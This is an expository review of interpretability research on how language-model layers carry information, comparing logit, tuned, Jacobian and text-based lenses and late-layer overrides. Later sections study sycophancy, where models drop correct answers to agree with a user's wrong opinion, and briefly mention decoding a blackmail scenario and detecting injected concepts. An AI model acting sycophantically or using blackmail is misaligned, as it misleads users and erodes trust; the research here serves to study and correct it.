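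### Does information about the next token peak early?

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) report in *The Generalization Ridge* that information about the correct next token often peaks before the last layer. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as working out how two people in a story are related, then estimated the mutual information between the hidden state at the last position and the correct next token. In most cases, the estimate rose until somewhere past the middle of the model and then fell. If models discard what doesn't help them predict the next token, we would expect it to keep rising up to the last layer. Chang and colleagues conclude that the layers around the peak hold the features that generalize best, while the last layers increasingly memorize patterns in the training data.

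Chang and colleagues' most detailed results come from GPT-2 Small and sequences of numbers that increase by a fixed step and wrap around to zero at a limit. With a limit of 5 and a step of 2, the sequence might go 1, 3, 0, 2, 4. A random number accompanies each term as a distraction, and the model has to predict the tenth term from the first nine. The limit was always 13 in training, but half of the test used other limits. They checked what the model would have answered if it had stopped after each layer.

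| Layer | Estimated information | Correct with a limit of 13 | Correct with other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.29 | 0.6% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.33 | 100% | 42.9% |
| 12 | 0.15 | 100% | 41.4% |

Between layers 11 and 12, the estimate falls by more than half, yet with a limit of 13 every answer is correct at both layers. If the right answer can always be read from a state, that state contains all the information about the answer, which is 3.7 bits for 13 equally likely answers. The fall in the estimate therefore can't mean that the model lost the answer for these sequences.

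The estimate doesn't match the results for other limits either. For those limits, accuracy falls by 14 points between layers 10 and 11, where the estimate stays the same, and by only 1.5 points where the estimate drops. The 14-point fall supports the general claim better than the estimate does, because it shows that later layers changed some of layer 10's correct answers.

The way the estimate works probably explains this. The estimate is higher when examples with similar hidden states also have correct answers with similar embeddings. If the last layer rearranges the states, the estimate can fall even though each state still determines the right answer. Each estimate also used only 50 to 100 examples.

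Chang and colleagues have some evidence, independent of the estimate, that the last layers are specialized. They froze the fine-tuned models and learned only one number per layer, which scaled that layer's contribution to the residual stream. Training these numbers on data like the original training data generally gave the last layers more weight than training them on a different kind of data. The difference disappeared for Llama on the number sequences, which were easy for it.

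### Which features stay readable

Li and Subramani trained probes at every layer to identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, linear probes identified the dictionary form with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, but this accuracy declined with depth in every group of models. It declined most in masked models and least in next-token models with more than 5 billion parameters. Accuracy for inflection stayed between about 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer.

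The contrast was similar in most of the other languages. Accuracy for dictionary forms was still 0.6 to 0.8 in the later layers for Russian and Chinese, but in Turkish, where a word can take many forms, it fell from 0.95 to 0.25. Accuracy for inflection was above 0.9 at most depths in every language except Turkish, where it was 0.8 to 0.9.

Part of the contrast may come from one task being harder than the other. There are far more dictionary forms than inflections, and Li and Subramani found that rare words caused many of the errors. A small loss of precision in the states could make many words hard to tell apart but leave past and present tense easy to distinguish.

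They also tried a small nonlinear probe, which was only slightly better at identifying dictionary forms. This is limited support for their suggestion that word identity takes on a more nonlinear form with depth, since if that were true, a nonlinear probe should recover much of what the linear one misses. But the probe had only 64 hidden units to distinguish a large number of words, so a bigger one might do better.

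As a control, Li and Subramani gave each word form a random label and trained the same probes to predict it. At every depth, the probes did about as well on the random labels as on the dictionary forms, so Li and Subramani conclude that the probes relied mostly on surface patterns. But predicting a random label requires recognizing the word form, so the control also tests whether the exact word is readable. Accuracy on the control must also have declined with depth, which supports the view that surface identity fades.

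Grammatical information may stay readable in deeper layers because it still helps predict what comes next. After "the dogs", the model needs the information that the noun is plural to choose "are" over "is", and the same would be true after "the cats". The exact word often matters too, but the model can convert much of its influence into predictions about the following words, and then it has less need for the word itself.

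The loss of word identity also seems to be learned in training rather than an unavoidable effect of depth. In OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, Li and Subramani found that dictionary forms were easiest to read early in training and tended to become harder to read later. Accuracy for inflection was high from the earliest versions they tested and changed little. Voita and colleagues cite a similar result for an older type of network, in which words were easier to identify from the states of untrained networks than from those of trained ones.

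## What do intermediate layers say when they are decoded early?

When researchers decode the middle layers of a language model, they often find intermediate results, such as the 9 from 4 + 5 in "(4 + 5) × 3 =". In the last few layers, the next token takes their place. The decoding tools, called lenses, turn a hidden state into a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. A lens can show that a result is readable at some layer, but not that it is gone, because a token can drop down the ranking while the information stays in the hidden state.

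### The logit lens

The simplest lens treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one. It applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix U to the state at layer l:

logit lens = softmax(U norm(h(l)))

A pseudonymous researcher introduced the logit lens in 2020 in experiments on GPT-2, and it requires no training. The last hidden state is h(l), the hidden state at layer l, plus everything that later layers add, so the logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if those additions were zero.

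The logit lens can fail even when a model has lost no information. For example, a model could rotate its hidden states at every layer and undo the rotations at the end. Its output would be the same, but the logit lens would give nonsense at every layer except the last. The method works as well as it does because layers add to the residual stream, so a direction that stands for a token at the end often has a related meaning a few layers earlier.

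In GPT-2, the readouts converge fairly steadily on the final prediction. In one test, the largest version was given the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, which includes the word "autoregressive". After "aut", the first piece of that word, the top readout at an intermediate layer was "oreceptor", and in later layers it changed to "oregressive". Many predictions were roughly right by the middle of the model, and the remaining layers mostly reordered the leading candidates.

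The earliest layers are harder to interpret. Their readouts were often meaningless, and the token that the model had just read almost never ranked first. But that token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands in a vocabulary of about 50,000, where a random token would rank around 25,000th on average. This suggests that GPT-2 doesn't discard its input straight away. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so a state that consisted mostly of the token's embedding would make the model repeat its input. The first layer has to outweigh or cancel the embedding's direction, but the token's identity can remain in other directions, where a probe could still read it.

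Another test used a text that explained what people sometimes mean by "plasma" and then continued, "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but in the predictions decoded from the final position, the word ranked low until the last few layers. The model had access to the word all along, because attention could retrieve it from its first occurrence.

### Where the logit lens misleads

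Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens often fails on models other than GPT-2. In the open models BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top-ranked token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, even a variant of the logit lens that keeps the model's last layer gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on a sample text.

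They also found that the logit lens is biased, which means that it gives some tokens too much probability and others too little, whatever the text. To measure this, they averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the model's output and once for the lens at a given layer. If p(v) and q(v) are these two averages for token v, the bias is

D(p ‖ q) = the sum over all tokens v of p(v) log₂(p(v) / q(v))

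This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the averages are identical. For GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. A bias of 5 bits means that the lens underestimates the probability of the tokens the model predicts by a typical factor of 32. For comparison, the average outputs of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits. A token may therefore rise or fall from one layer to the next because the lens's bias changes rather than because the information in the state does.

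Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for the errors. First, the updates from later layers don't average to zero. If those layers always add roughly the same vector, the unembedding relies on it, but the logit lens leaves it out. Second, the model represents the same things differently at different depths. In Pythia 12B, the patterns of variation in the hidden states differed more between layers that were further apart, and they changed especially sharply at the end. A few entries in the hidden states also have very large values at some layers but not others, which can distort the scores.

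### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both. Before the usual normalization and unembedding, it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix A(l) and adds a constant vector b(l), with a separate pair for each layer:

tuned lens = softmax(U norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l)))

The constant b(l) stands in for what the later layers add on average, and the matrix A(l) maps the layer's directions to those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained A(l) and b(l) to minimize the average KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's, starting from the logit lens, with A(l) as the identity matrix. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and an eight-GPU machine could train the lenses for a whole model in under an hour.

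The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the token that actually came next in the text. A lens trained on the actual next tokens could learn things about language that the model hasn't learned, much as a powerful probe can learn the task itself. Learning those things wouldn't help a lens match the model's output.

Across models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens and had far less bias. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A lens trained for one layer usually did nearly as well on neighboring layers, so the model's representations seem to change gradually.

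Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the tuned lens relies on the same directions as the model. They searched for the directions in Pythia 410M's hidden states whose removal most changed the lens's predictions, then removed those directions from the state at layer 18 and let the model finish its computation. The directions that mattered most to the lens tended to matter most to the model's output (rank correlation 0.89), and none mattered only to the lens. The model was more sensitive than the lens, and even the directions with the least influence on its output had a small effect, so the lens probably misses some of what the model uses.

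### Predicting the answer instead of reading the state

The tuned lens can hide intermediate results because it is trained to match the model's final output. For "(4 + 5) × 3 =", that output is 27, so training penalizes the lens for ranking "9" above "27" at any layer. The lens applies only a matrix and a constant, so it can't multiply 9 by 3, but it can learn that similar states usually lead to a two-digit number and score likely answers above "9".

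*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers compared the tuned lens with the logit lens and their own method, the Jacobian lens. In one prompt, the model had to identify the planet Mars before it could answer "red". The table shows the top-ranked tokens at increasing depths, given as a percentage of the way through the model.

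| Lens | Readout |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | Meaningless fragments below 58% depth, later "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" from 38% depth onward |
| Jacobian lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

"Mars" appeared in the tuned lens's ranking at some layers, but likely outputs ranked above it. Someone who used only the tuned lens could conclude that the model had reached the answer without an intermediate step.

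In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens did better than the logit lens largely because of the constant b(l). When the researchers removed it, the two lenses gave almost the same readouts there. The constant is the same for every text, so it can improve the average prediction, for instance by favoring common tokens, without using the hidden state. A lens can therefore predict the output more accurately without revealing more about the layer.

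### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is a way to estimate what a hidden state tends to make the model output, either next or later in the text. It uses the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which the entries of the final hidden states change as one slightly increases each entry of the state at layer l. The table has a row for each entry of the final state and a column for each entry of the earlier one.

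The lens uses an average of many such tables. If h(l, t) is the state at layer l and token position t, then

J(l) = the average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

over all positions t, over t′ equal to t or any later position, and over many prompts. The lens multiplies a hidden state by this matrix before applying the normalization and unembedding:

Jacobian lens = softmax(U norm(J(l) h(l)))

With J(l) as the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

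Suppose a middle layer stores the 9 along a direction u that is orthogonal to the unembedding vector for "9". Then u adds nothing to the logit lens's score for "9". Suppose later layers also convert u into the output direction for "9" when the model is about to output that number. If adding one unit of u at the middle layer raises the final state's component along that output direction by 0.4 on average, the Jacobian lens includes that 0.4 in its score for "9".

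Averaging over many prompts separates the 9 from its use in any one of them. A small push along u might mainly favor "27" in "(4 + 5) × 3 =" and "81" after "the square of nine is". These effects depend on the text and largely average out, while the tendency to make the model output "9" recurs. However, the average can be a poor description of how the later layers treat a particular state.

The researchers computed J(l) from 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, similar to those used in pretraining. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they left out the last layer and measured the effect on the state just before it, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. Ten texts were enough to beat the other two lenses, and variations in the method made little difference.

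### How well the three lenses find intermediate steps

The researchers compared the lenses on six sets of prompts whose intermediate steps were known in advance and appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. One set tested the order of operations in arithmetic, and another required the model to plan a rhyme. The researchers counted a step as found if a lens ranked it near the top at any layer, and they varied the cutoff.

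The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on two of them and substantially on the other four, including arithmetic. The tuned lens did worst. It recovered almost nothing on two sets where the next token was a period or a line break, as one would expect from a lens that mostly shows the next token.

This test doesn't show that the model uses the directions behind the readouts, so the researchers also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate step and measured how much the output changed. On questions that required an unspoken step, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the others. But the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's output, and the tuned lens was the best.

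This fits with Belrose and colleagues' finding that directions with more influence on the tuned lens's output also tend to have more influence on the model's. Those directions can represent the answer rather than the steps before it. The comparison comes from the developers of the Jacobian lens and covers only their company's models. The interventions make it more convincing because they measure an effect on the model, which doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the readouts.

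### Arithmetic in the readouts

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 3.2-3B and found that the intermediate result ranked first at some layer in 63.6 percent of prompts. They counted only the 4,401 of 8,547 prompts that the model answered correctly, and they treated different forms of a number, such as "11" and "eleven", as the same result.

The result appeared most often around layers 18 and 19. In every case, it reached the top of the ranking only after the layer's MLP had added its output. Attention in earlier layers was also necessary. When the researchers set the first layer's attention output to zero, the model got 95.7 percent of the answers wrong. Doing the same at any layer after 19 had little effect. A plausible explanation is that attention first brings the numbers and operators together, and MLPs then produce the intermediate result in a form that the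 unembedding can decode.

The 63.6 percent figure is less precise than it looks. The paper describes searching the ten highest-ranked tokens, but its results refer to the highest-ranked one. The main results also have no chance baseline, which matters because small numbers are likely to rank highly somewhere in a model that is about to output a number. And the dataset description doesn't exclude expressions such as "(4 + 5) × 1 =", where the intermediate result and the answer are both 9, so a 9 in the readout wouldn't be evidence of an intermediate step.

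The remaining 1,602 prompts don't show that the model lost anything, since it answered them correctly too. It may have reached the answer another way or represented the intermediate result in a direction that the logit lens doesn't decode. The intermediate result may also have ranked second among the decoded tokens.

In one example from the Claude study, intermediate layers decoded to a calculation unrelated to the text the model was writing. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. They applied the Jacobian lens at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". The early readouts contained "arithmetic" and "math", and deeper layers produced "nine", then "seven". In the last layers, the readout changed to "edly", the rest of the copied word.

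Neither number appeared in the copied sentence or helped to predict its next token, so the model's output can't explain why they were in the readout. When the researchers repeated the test with many expressions and gave no instruction, their results almost never appeared in the readout. But just mentioning the target in the prompt had nearly as much effect as telling the model to concentrate on it. So the numbers are good evidence that the model did the calculation, but weaker evidence that the instruction caused it.

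It is less certain that the model calculates with the directions the lens finds for numbers. In another experiment, the researchers used prompts that could apply the same operation to either of two concepts, and swapped the concepts' directions. The answer changed to match the new concept in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but in none of the 48 with number words. The model may calculate with small numbers in a part of the state that the lens doesn't read, or its directions for them may differ from the lens's. Swaps did work when Claude reported the length of a line of text. Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65.

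### The switch to the next token

The change from "seven" to "edly" is typical of the last layers. In the Claude study, the Jacobian lens's top tokens rarely matched the model's next token in the first third of the model. They matched somewhat more often through the middle, and the match rate jumped in the last few layers, starting at about 92 percent depth. In the middle layers, the same token often stayed at the top across neighboring positions in the text, as one would expect of a topic or a task, but near the end the top token changed from position to position.

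Some of this follows from how the lens works. Close to the last layer, few computations remain, so J(l) does little more than rescale the state, and the Jacobian lens becomes nearly the same as the logit lens. After the last layer, both give the model's next-token prediction, as must any lens that ends with the unembedding. The study also found that the change comes late and suddenly, which doesn't follow from the method.

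An intervention gives independent evidence that late layers play a different role. The researchers wrote 63 descriptions that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked Claude to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" in late layers (75 to 92 percent depth) made Claude less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it between 38 and 54 percent depth hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but when Claude was supposed to avoid the implied answer, it failed about five times as often. The direction seems to represent which country the text is about at the earlier depths, while at the later depths it mainly makes the model say the name.

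The switch doesn't show whether the last layers removed the 7 or left it in place and added a much stronger signal for "edly". The same ambiguity applies to claims that the last layers suppress a correct answer, when those claims are based on its disappearance from the readout.

### A small but important part of the state

The directions that the Jacobian lens reads account for at most 10 percent of the variance of Claude's hidden states, beyond what the same number of random directions explains. The lens has one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, enough of these directions could rebuild any state exactly, so the researchers tried to rebuild each state from a limited number, typically about 25, using only positive amounts of each.

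The figure depends on these limits, but it does mean that a list of top tokens leaves most of the state undescribed. Because a few very large entries can dominate a state's variance, the figure doesn't mean that the lens recovers a tenth of the information.

The readable part has a large effect on some kinds of reasoning. For 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the researchers built a direction for that step from the average hidden states of other prompts that implied it. They split each direction into a readable part, which the lens's directions could reproduce and which held 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the readable part for that of another concept changed the answer accordingly in 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for swapping the much larger remainder. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the readable part at its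 normal value, the answer changed in only 6 percent of trials, so most of the remainder's effect came from its influence on the readable part at later layers.

In another test, they removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. With the widest range, Claude's accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero, but it recognized sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The removal hurt its performance on math problems much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

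In the middle of the model, the next layer's MLP responded up to about ten times as strongly to the lens's directions as to random ones. This may help explain why a result along one of these directions can have a large effect on later layers even if it makes up little of the residual stream.

### What a missing token shows

A lens ranks tokens against one another, so a token can fall without any change to the part of the state that represents it. Suppose that at layer 20 the logit lens gives "9" a score of 12 and "27" a score of 8, and all other scores are negligible. The softmax gives "9" a probability of 98 percent. Later layers then raise "27" to 18 and leave "9" at 12. The probability of "9" is now 0.2 percent, although the state contains exactly as much of the 9 as before. (In a real model, normalization would also lower the score of "9" as the stream grew.)

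Claude can also use information that doesn't appear in the readout. The researchers gave it 11 passages with line breaks at a regular width and asked it to continue them. Claude broke its lines at about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length, but the Jacobian lens's readouts contained almost no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line instead, numbers appeared at many positions. The model had information about the length in both cases, but it was in a form the lens could decode only in the second.

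The same was true of grammatical tense. A linear probe that did not use the lens's directions responded strongly when Claude processed a sentence in the past tense, yet the word "past" ranked low in the lens's output. The lens detects states that would make the model output "past", and a model can process the past tense without being close to outputting that word.

A token's presence in a readout also doesn't show whether the model uses it. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with the one for "French" changed Claude's answer when it had to name the language or an author who wrote in it. But when Claude had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish after the replacement.

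A lens can suggest where to look for a result, but it doesn't replace a probe or an intervention. Lenses are least informative in the first third of the model, where even the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. It is unclear whether those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether they contain something that the lens can't read.

### Decoders that answer in sentences

All three lenses rank single tokens, so they can miss anything that takes several tokens to express. When Claude read about an opportunity for blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed "black", and for "photosynthesis" it showed "phot". Even a list of complete words, such as "spider, legs, eight", doesn't show how the words are related.

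Some newer decoders describe a hidden state in free text instead. One inserts the state into a new prompt and has the model itself explain it. Another trains a model to answer questions about hidden states. A third, the natural language autoencoder, trains two models together, one to describe the state in words and one to reconstruct it from the description.

A decoder of this kind is itself a language model, so it can fill in what the state lacks. A linear probe can similarly compute a sum that the state doesn't contain, but a language model can add almost any fact or inference. Given a state about an animal that spins webs, the decoder could supply "spider" from its own knowledge. Training two models together adds another risk, because the second can learn to use details that the first has invented.

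The Claude study describes the oracle lens, a decoder meant to reduce this risk. It produces short phrases, and a separate model turns each phrase into a direction. The researchers trained that second model in advance and kept it fixed while they trained the oracle lens, so it couldn't adapt to invented details. The phrases count as a good description only if a weighted sum of their directions comes close to the actual state. In the blackmail example, the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing" where the Jacobian lens had only "black". But in Claude Haiku 4.5, its phrases accounted for just 31 percent of the variance in the states after rescaling. A phrase can also help to reconstruct a state without being accurate in every detail.

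Disagreements between decoders are hard to resolve. In one conversation, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. According to a natural language autoencoder, Claude had represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka". The Jacobian lens showed no Russian words at those early positions. The autoencoder may have added the detail, or the information may have been in a form that the Jacobian lens can't read. The comparison couldn't show which decoder was right, because the researchers had treated the autoencoder's results as the correct answers.

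## Do the final layers suppress answers the model had already computed?

Later layers sometimes suppress an answer that an intermediate layer favored, meaning that they lower its score. A few experiments show this clearly, but none shows that the later layers erased the answer from the hidden state. In several other examples, the later layers are following a misleading prompt, or the model may never have produced the correct answer.

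### A signal that fades in the last layers

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can tell that someone has interfered with its hidden states. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers. For each of nine concepts, such as cats, love and programming, they found a direction that represents the concept by comparing the model's hidden states on prompts about it with those on neutral prompts.

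They added this direction to the hidden states in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first message and a fixed reply. They stopped before the second message, which asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The text was the same with and without an injection, so the model could detect the injection only from the keys and values stored for the first exchange.

By default, the model almost always answered no. The average probability of "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and quoted a paper on introspection in Claude. The probability of "yes" rose to 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one.

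Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how likely "yes" was in the layers before the output. From about layer 48, "yes" was more likely in runs with an injection than without one. The gap was widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" with an injection approached 100 percent. That probability then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. They found this pattern across their prompts.

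### Did the model detect the injection?

An injection might make the model more inclined to say yes to any question. To check, the researchers asked it 34 unrelated questions. With the same wording of the task, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with clear answers, and by up to 8 points on questions of taste or definition, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On four questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it rose by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, it changed more on these questions than on the one about injections. Part of the effect may therefore come from the model's tendency to say yes when uncertain, but this can't explain the 39-point rise with the explanatory document. Random noise of the same size as the concept directions raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points on average, compared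 with 21.1 for the concepts.

In another test, the model had to pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list. The researchers used the logit lens to read the probabilities of the digits, then calculated the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice. The maximum for nine equally likely concepts is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. At layer 62, the mutual information was 0.61 bits by default, 1.05 bits with the explanatory document, and 1.66 bits with the best of their 24 prompts. Like the "yes" signal, it fell in the last layers.

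A general tendency to say yes couldn't produce that result, because choosing the right number requires information about the concept. But the choices were very uneven. With the explanatory document, the lens gave the correct number a probability of 99.7 percent for programming and 95.6 percent for truth, but less than 1 percent for cats and bread. It also often favored programming and truth when the researchers had injected a different concept.

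The result shows that information about the concept persisted, but not that the model recognized it as an injection. Lederman and Mahowald made this objection in a separate paper, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept it. The mutual information was highest with a prompt on which the model detected injections no better than chance.

Smaller tests on two larger models gave mixed results. Accuracy in the table is the average of the share of injections the model detected and the share of injection-free runs it identified correctly, so guessing gives 50 percent. The last column shows the highest value across all prompts.

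| Model | Accuracy, no document | Accuracy, explanatory document | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% | 1.66 bits |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% | 1.19 bits |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% | 0.92 bits |

Llama did worse with the document because it answered yes in 97 percent of runs without an injection. But the signal faded in the last layers of all three models, so the late drop is a more consistent finding than the document's benefit.

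### What a probability of 100 percent means at layer 60

A model's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives an 80 percent probability are right 80 percent of the time. Training adjusts only the probabilities at the output, so those the logit lens reads from layer 60 may not be calibrated. A reading near 100 percent therefore doesn't mean that the model was almost certain of the injection. The difference between runs with and without an injection is better evidence, because a lens bias shared by both runs can't create a gap between them.

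The last layers must have made "no" more likely, not just changed how confident the answer is. Lower confidence alone would have moved the probability of "yes" toward 50 percent, but it ended up at 0.3 percent.

The final layers could have favored "no" by the same amount with or without an injection. Suppose that at layer 60 the lens gives "yes" a probability of 98 percent with an injection and 50 percent without one, which are odds of 49 to 1 and 1 to 1. If the final layers then divide both odds by 10,000, the probabilities fall to about 0.49 percent and 0.01 percent. The gap between them shrinks from 48 percentage points to about half a point, but the odds of "yes" are still 49 times as high with an injection.

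In the real output, the odds of "yes" by default were about 1.5 times as high with an injection as without one. With the explanatory document, they were about 80 times as high. Both figures are rough because they come from averages over concepts. If the default ratio was much higher than 1.5 at layer 60, the last layers weakened the signal itself. If it was already about 1.5, they only added a constant preference for "no". The two cases are hard to distinguish because the published curves show probabilities rather than odds.

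### Late layers that follow a misleading prompt

Late layers can also override an answer because the prompt points to another one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 labeled examples of a classification task and then a new item to classify. The labels were correct in one version and consistently wrong in another, so that a model might see every positive review labeled "negative".

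Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to measure each layer's accuracy on 14 datasets. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong labels up to about layer 13. After that, it rose with correct labels and fell with wrong ones. With wrong labels, decoding layer 16 worked better than running the full model on all but one dataset. The ten other models they tested also did better when stopped early.

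The lens's bias matters less here than in most studies because Halawi and colleagues compared each label's probability with that label's own median over the dataset, which corrects for a constant preference for one label.

They also removed parts of the late layers. The table shows accuracy after examples with wrong labels.

| Model | Full model | No late attention | No late MLPs | No late layers |
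|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

The last column only repeats the logit lens result. Removing only attention is more informative because it shows which components cause the override. The effect is clear in GPT-J, smaller in GPT2-XL and absent in GPT-NeoX.

In GPT-J, the researchers traced part of the effect to attention heads that attend to the labels of earlier items from the same class as the new one and raise those labels' scores. Removing five of these heads, chosen on a toy task, closed an average of 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong ones, while removing five random heads barely helped.

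This is good evidence that late attention heads can change an answer, but the change may not be a mistake. After 40 examples in which positive reviews are labeled "negative", the most plausible continuation for another positive review is "negative", and training rewards plausible continuations. The heads can also change the answer without removing the correct one, by raising the other label's score.

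*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found the same decline in later layers on all its tasks, and proposed stopping the model early when its context may be harmful. Stopping early did little damage at some settings when the context was helpful.

### Agreeing with a wrong opinion

Models also change correct answers when a user states a wrong opinion, which is called sycophancy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) uses the logit lens to track the correct answer's probability through the layers. The researchers replaced the hidden state at a critical layer with the one from a run without the opinion to suppress sycophancy, and made the opposite swap to induce it.

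*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a similar intervention on Gemma 2 2B. Replacing the prompt's hidden states with those from a neutral version of the prompt avoided sycophancy in 86 percent of cases, and replacing them only at layer 20 avoided it in 65 percent. Because the swap changes everything in the state, the layer 20 result shows that the state there largely determines the answer, but not that a later layer had suppressed the correct one.

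The change doesn't necessarily happen near the output, either. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) places the critical layer in Mistral-7B-Instruct at 17 of 32. It also identifies attention heads whose output seems to carry the wrong answer itself. Moving that output into an unrelated question made the first question's wrong answer much more likely. As with the false labels, the heads seem to add support for the wrong answer rather than delete the correct one.

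*Not Just RLHF* (2026) comes closer to testing what remains at the last layer. The researchers trained a linear probe at every layer to identify the correct answer out of four, using runs without social pressure. They then applied the same probes to runs in which other agents had pushed the model toward a wrong answer. In five versions of the test, the last-layer probe was right in 0.5 to 18.3 percent of cases, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

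An accuracy that far below chance means the probe is detecting a wrong answer rather than finding no information. In most of the runs used to train the probe, the correct answer was probably also the one the model was about to give, so the probe may have learned to read the model's upcoming choice. Testing whether the state also still contained the correct answer would require training a new probe on runs under pressure.

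*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) uses the tuned lens to study sycophancy because the logit lens can be unreliable. But the tuned lens can hide intermediate results, so it could miss a correct answer that is present in earlier layers but not in the output.

### Correct components that are outvoted

An answer can be outscored by another even if no layer suppresses it. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran et al., 2025) studied how seven models close parentheses in code. The line "print(str(str(str(123", for example, needs four closing parentheses, and the models' vocabularies have a single token for four of them. All the models did well when one or two were needed, but the four GPT-2 models always failed when four were needed.

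The researchers applied the unembedding to the output of individual attention heads and neurons to see which number of parentheses each one favored most. In CodeLlama-7b, one head in layer 30 of 32 favored the right number almost every time, while the model as a whole was right 96 percent of the time. That head was the only one of the model's 1,024 to reach 70 percent accuracy for all four numbers of parentheses. Another 27 heads did so for only one number.

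Rai and colleagues multiplied the output of the best heads by up to 2 to test whether the unreliable components were outweighing the reliable ones. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0 to about 100 percent when three or four parentheses were needed, without lowering it when one or two were needed. The right answer was therefore available in the model but too weak to determine the output. The same method helped less with arithmetic. Pythia-6.9b's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14.4 to 34.7 percent, while GPT-2 XL still got every addition wrong.

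The CodeLlama result shows how a model can give a wrong answer while support for the right one is still in the residual stream. It isn't a case of late layers overriding an earlier answer, because the most reliable head is near the end of the model. Rai and colleagues caution that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate the benefit. Their method also assumes that contributions are additive, so it could miss components that suppress others.

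### When an intermediate layer does better than the last

In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that decoding intermediate layers directly often gave more accurate answers than decoding the last one. Their method removes layers one at a time, each time choosing the layer whose removal gives the highest accuracy on a separate set of validation questions. Across nine benchmarks and five models, the best reduced version usually did better than the full model. Removing a single layer raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 39 to 59 percent on a difficult selection of GSM8K problems.

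That layer was the third of 32, so it probably wasn't suppressing a finished answer. On math problems, the best layers to remove were generally early and middle ones. On knowledge questions, removing later layers helped more, but the gains were smaller than on math. For ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, the method removed the last layer and several others from both Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama's accuracy rose from 89.0 to 90.4 percent, and Qwen's rose from 90.0 to 93.2 percent.

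Some of the largest gains from removing layers probably come from the format of the answers. Lucie 7B scored 13 percent on MMLU, a test with four options per question, and 54 percent with eight layers removed. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the full model must often have failed to give a valid answer. Format may also explain the math result for Llama. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the full model scored 60.7 percent on the same kind of problem, and removing layers brought no further improvement. The examples helped about as much as removing the layer had, which suggests that the full model could solve many of these problems but needed examples of how to present the solution.

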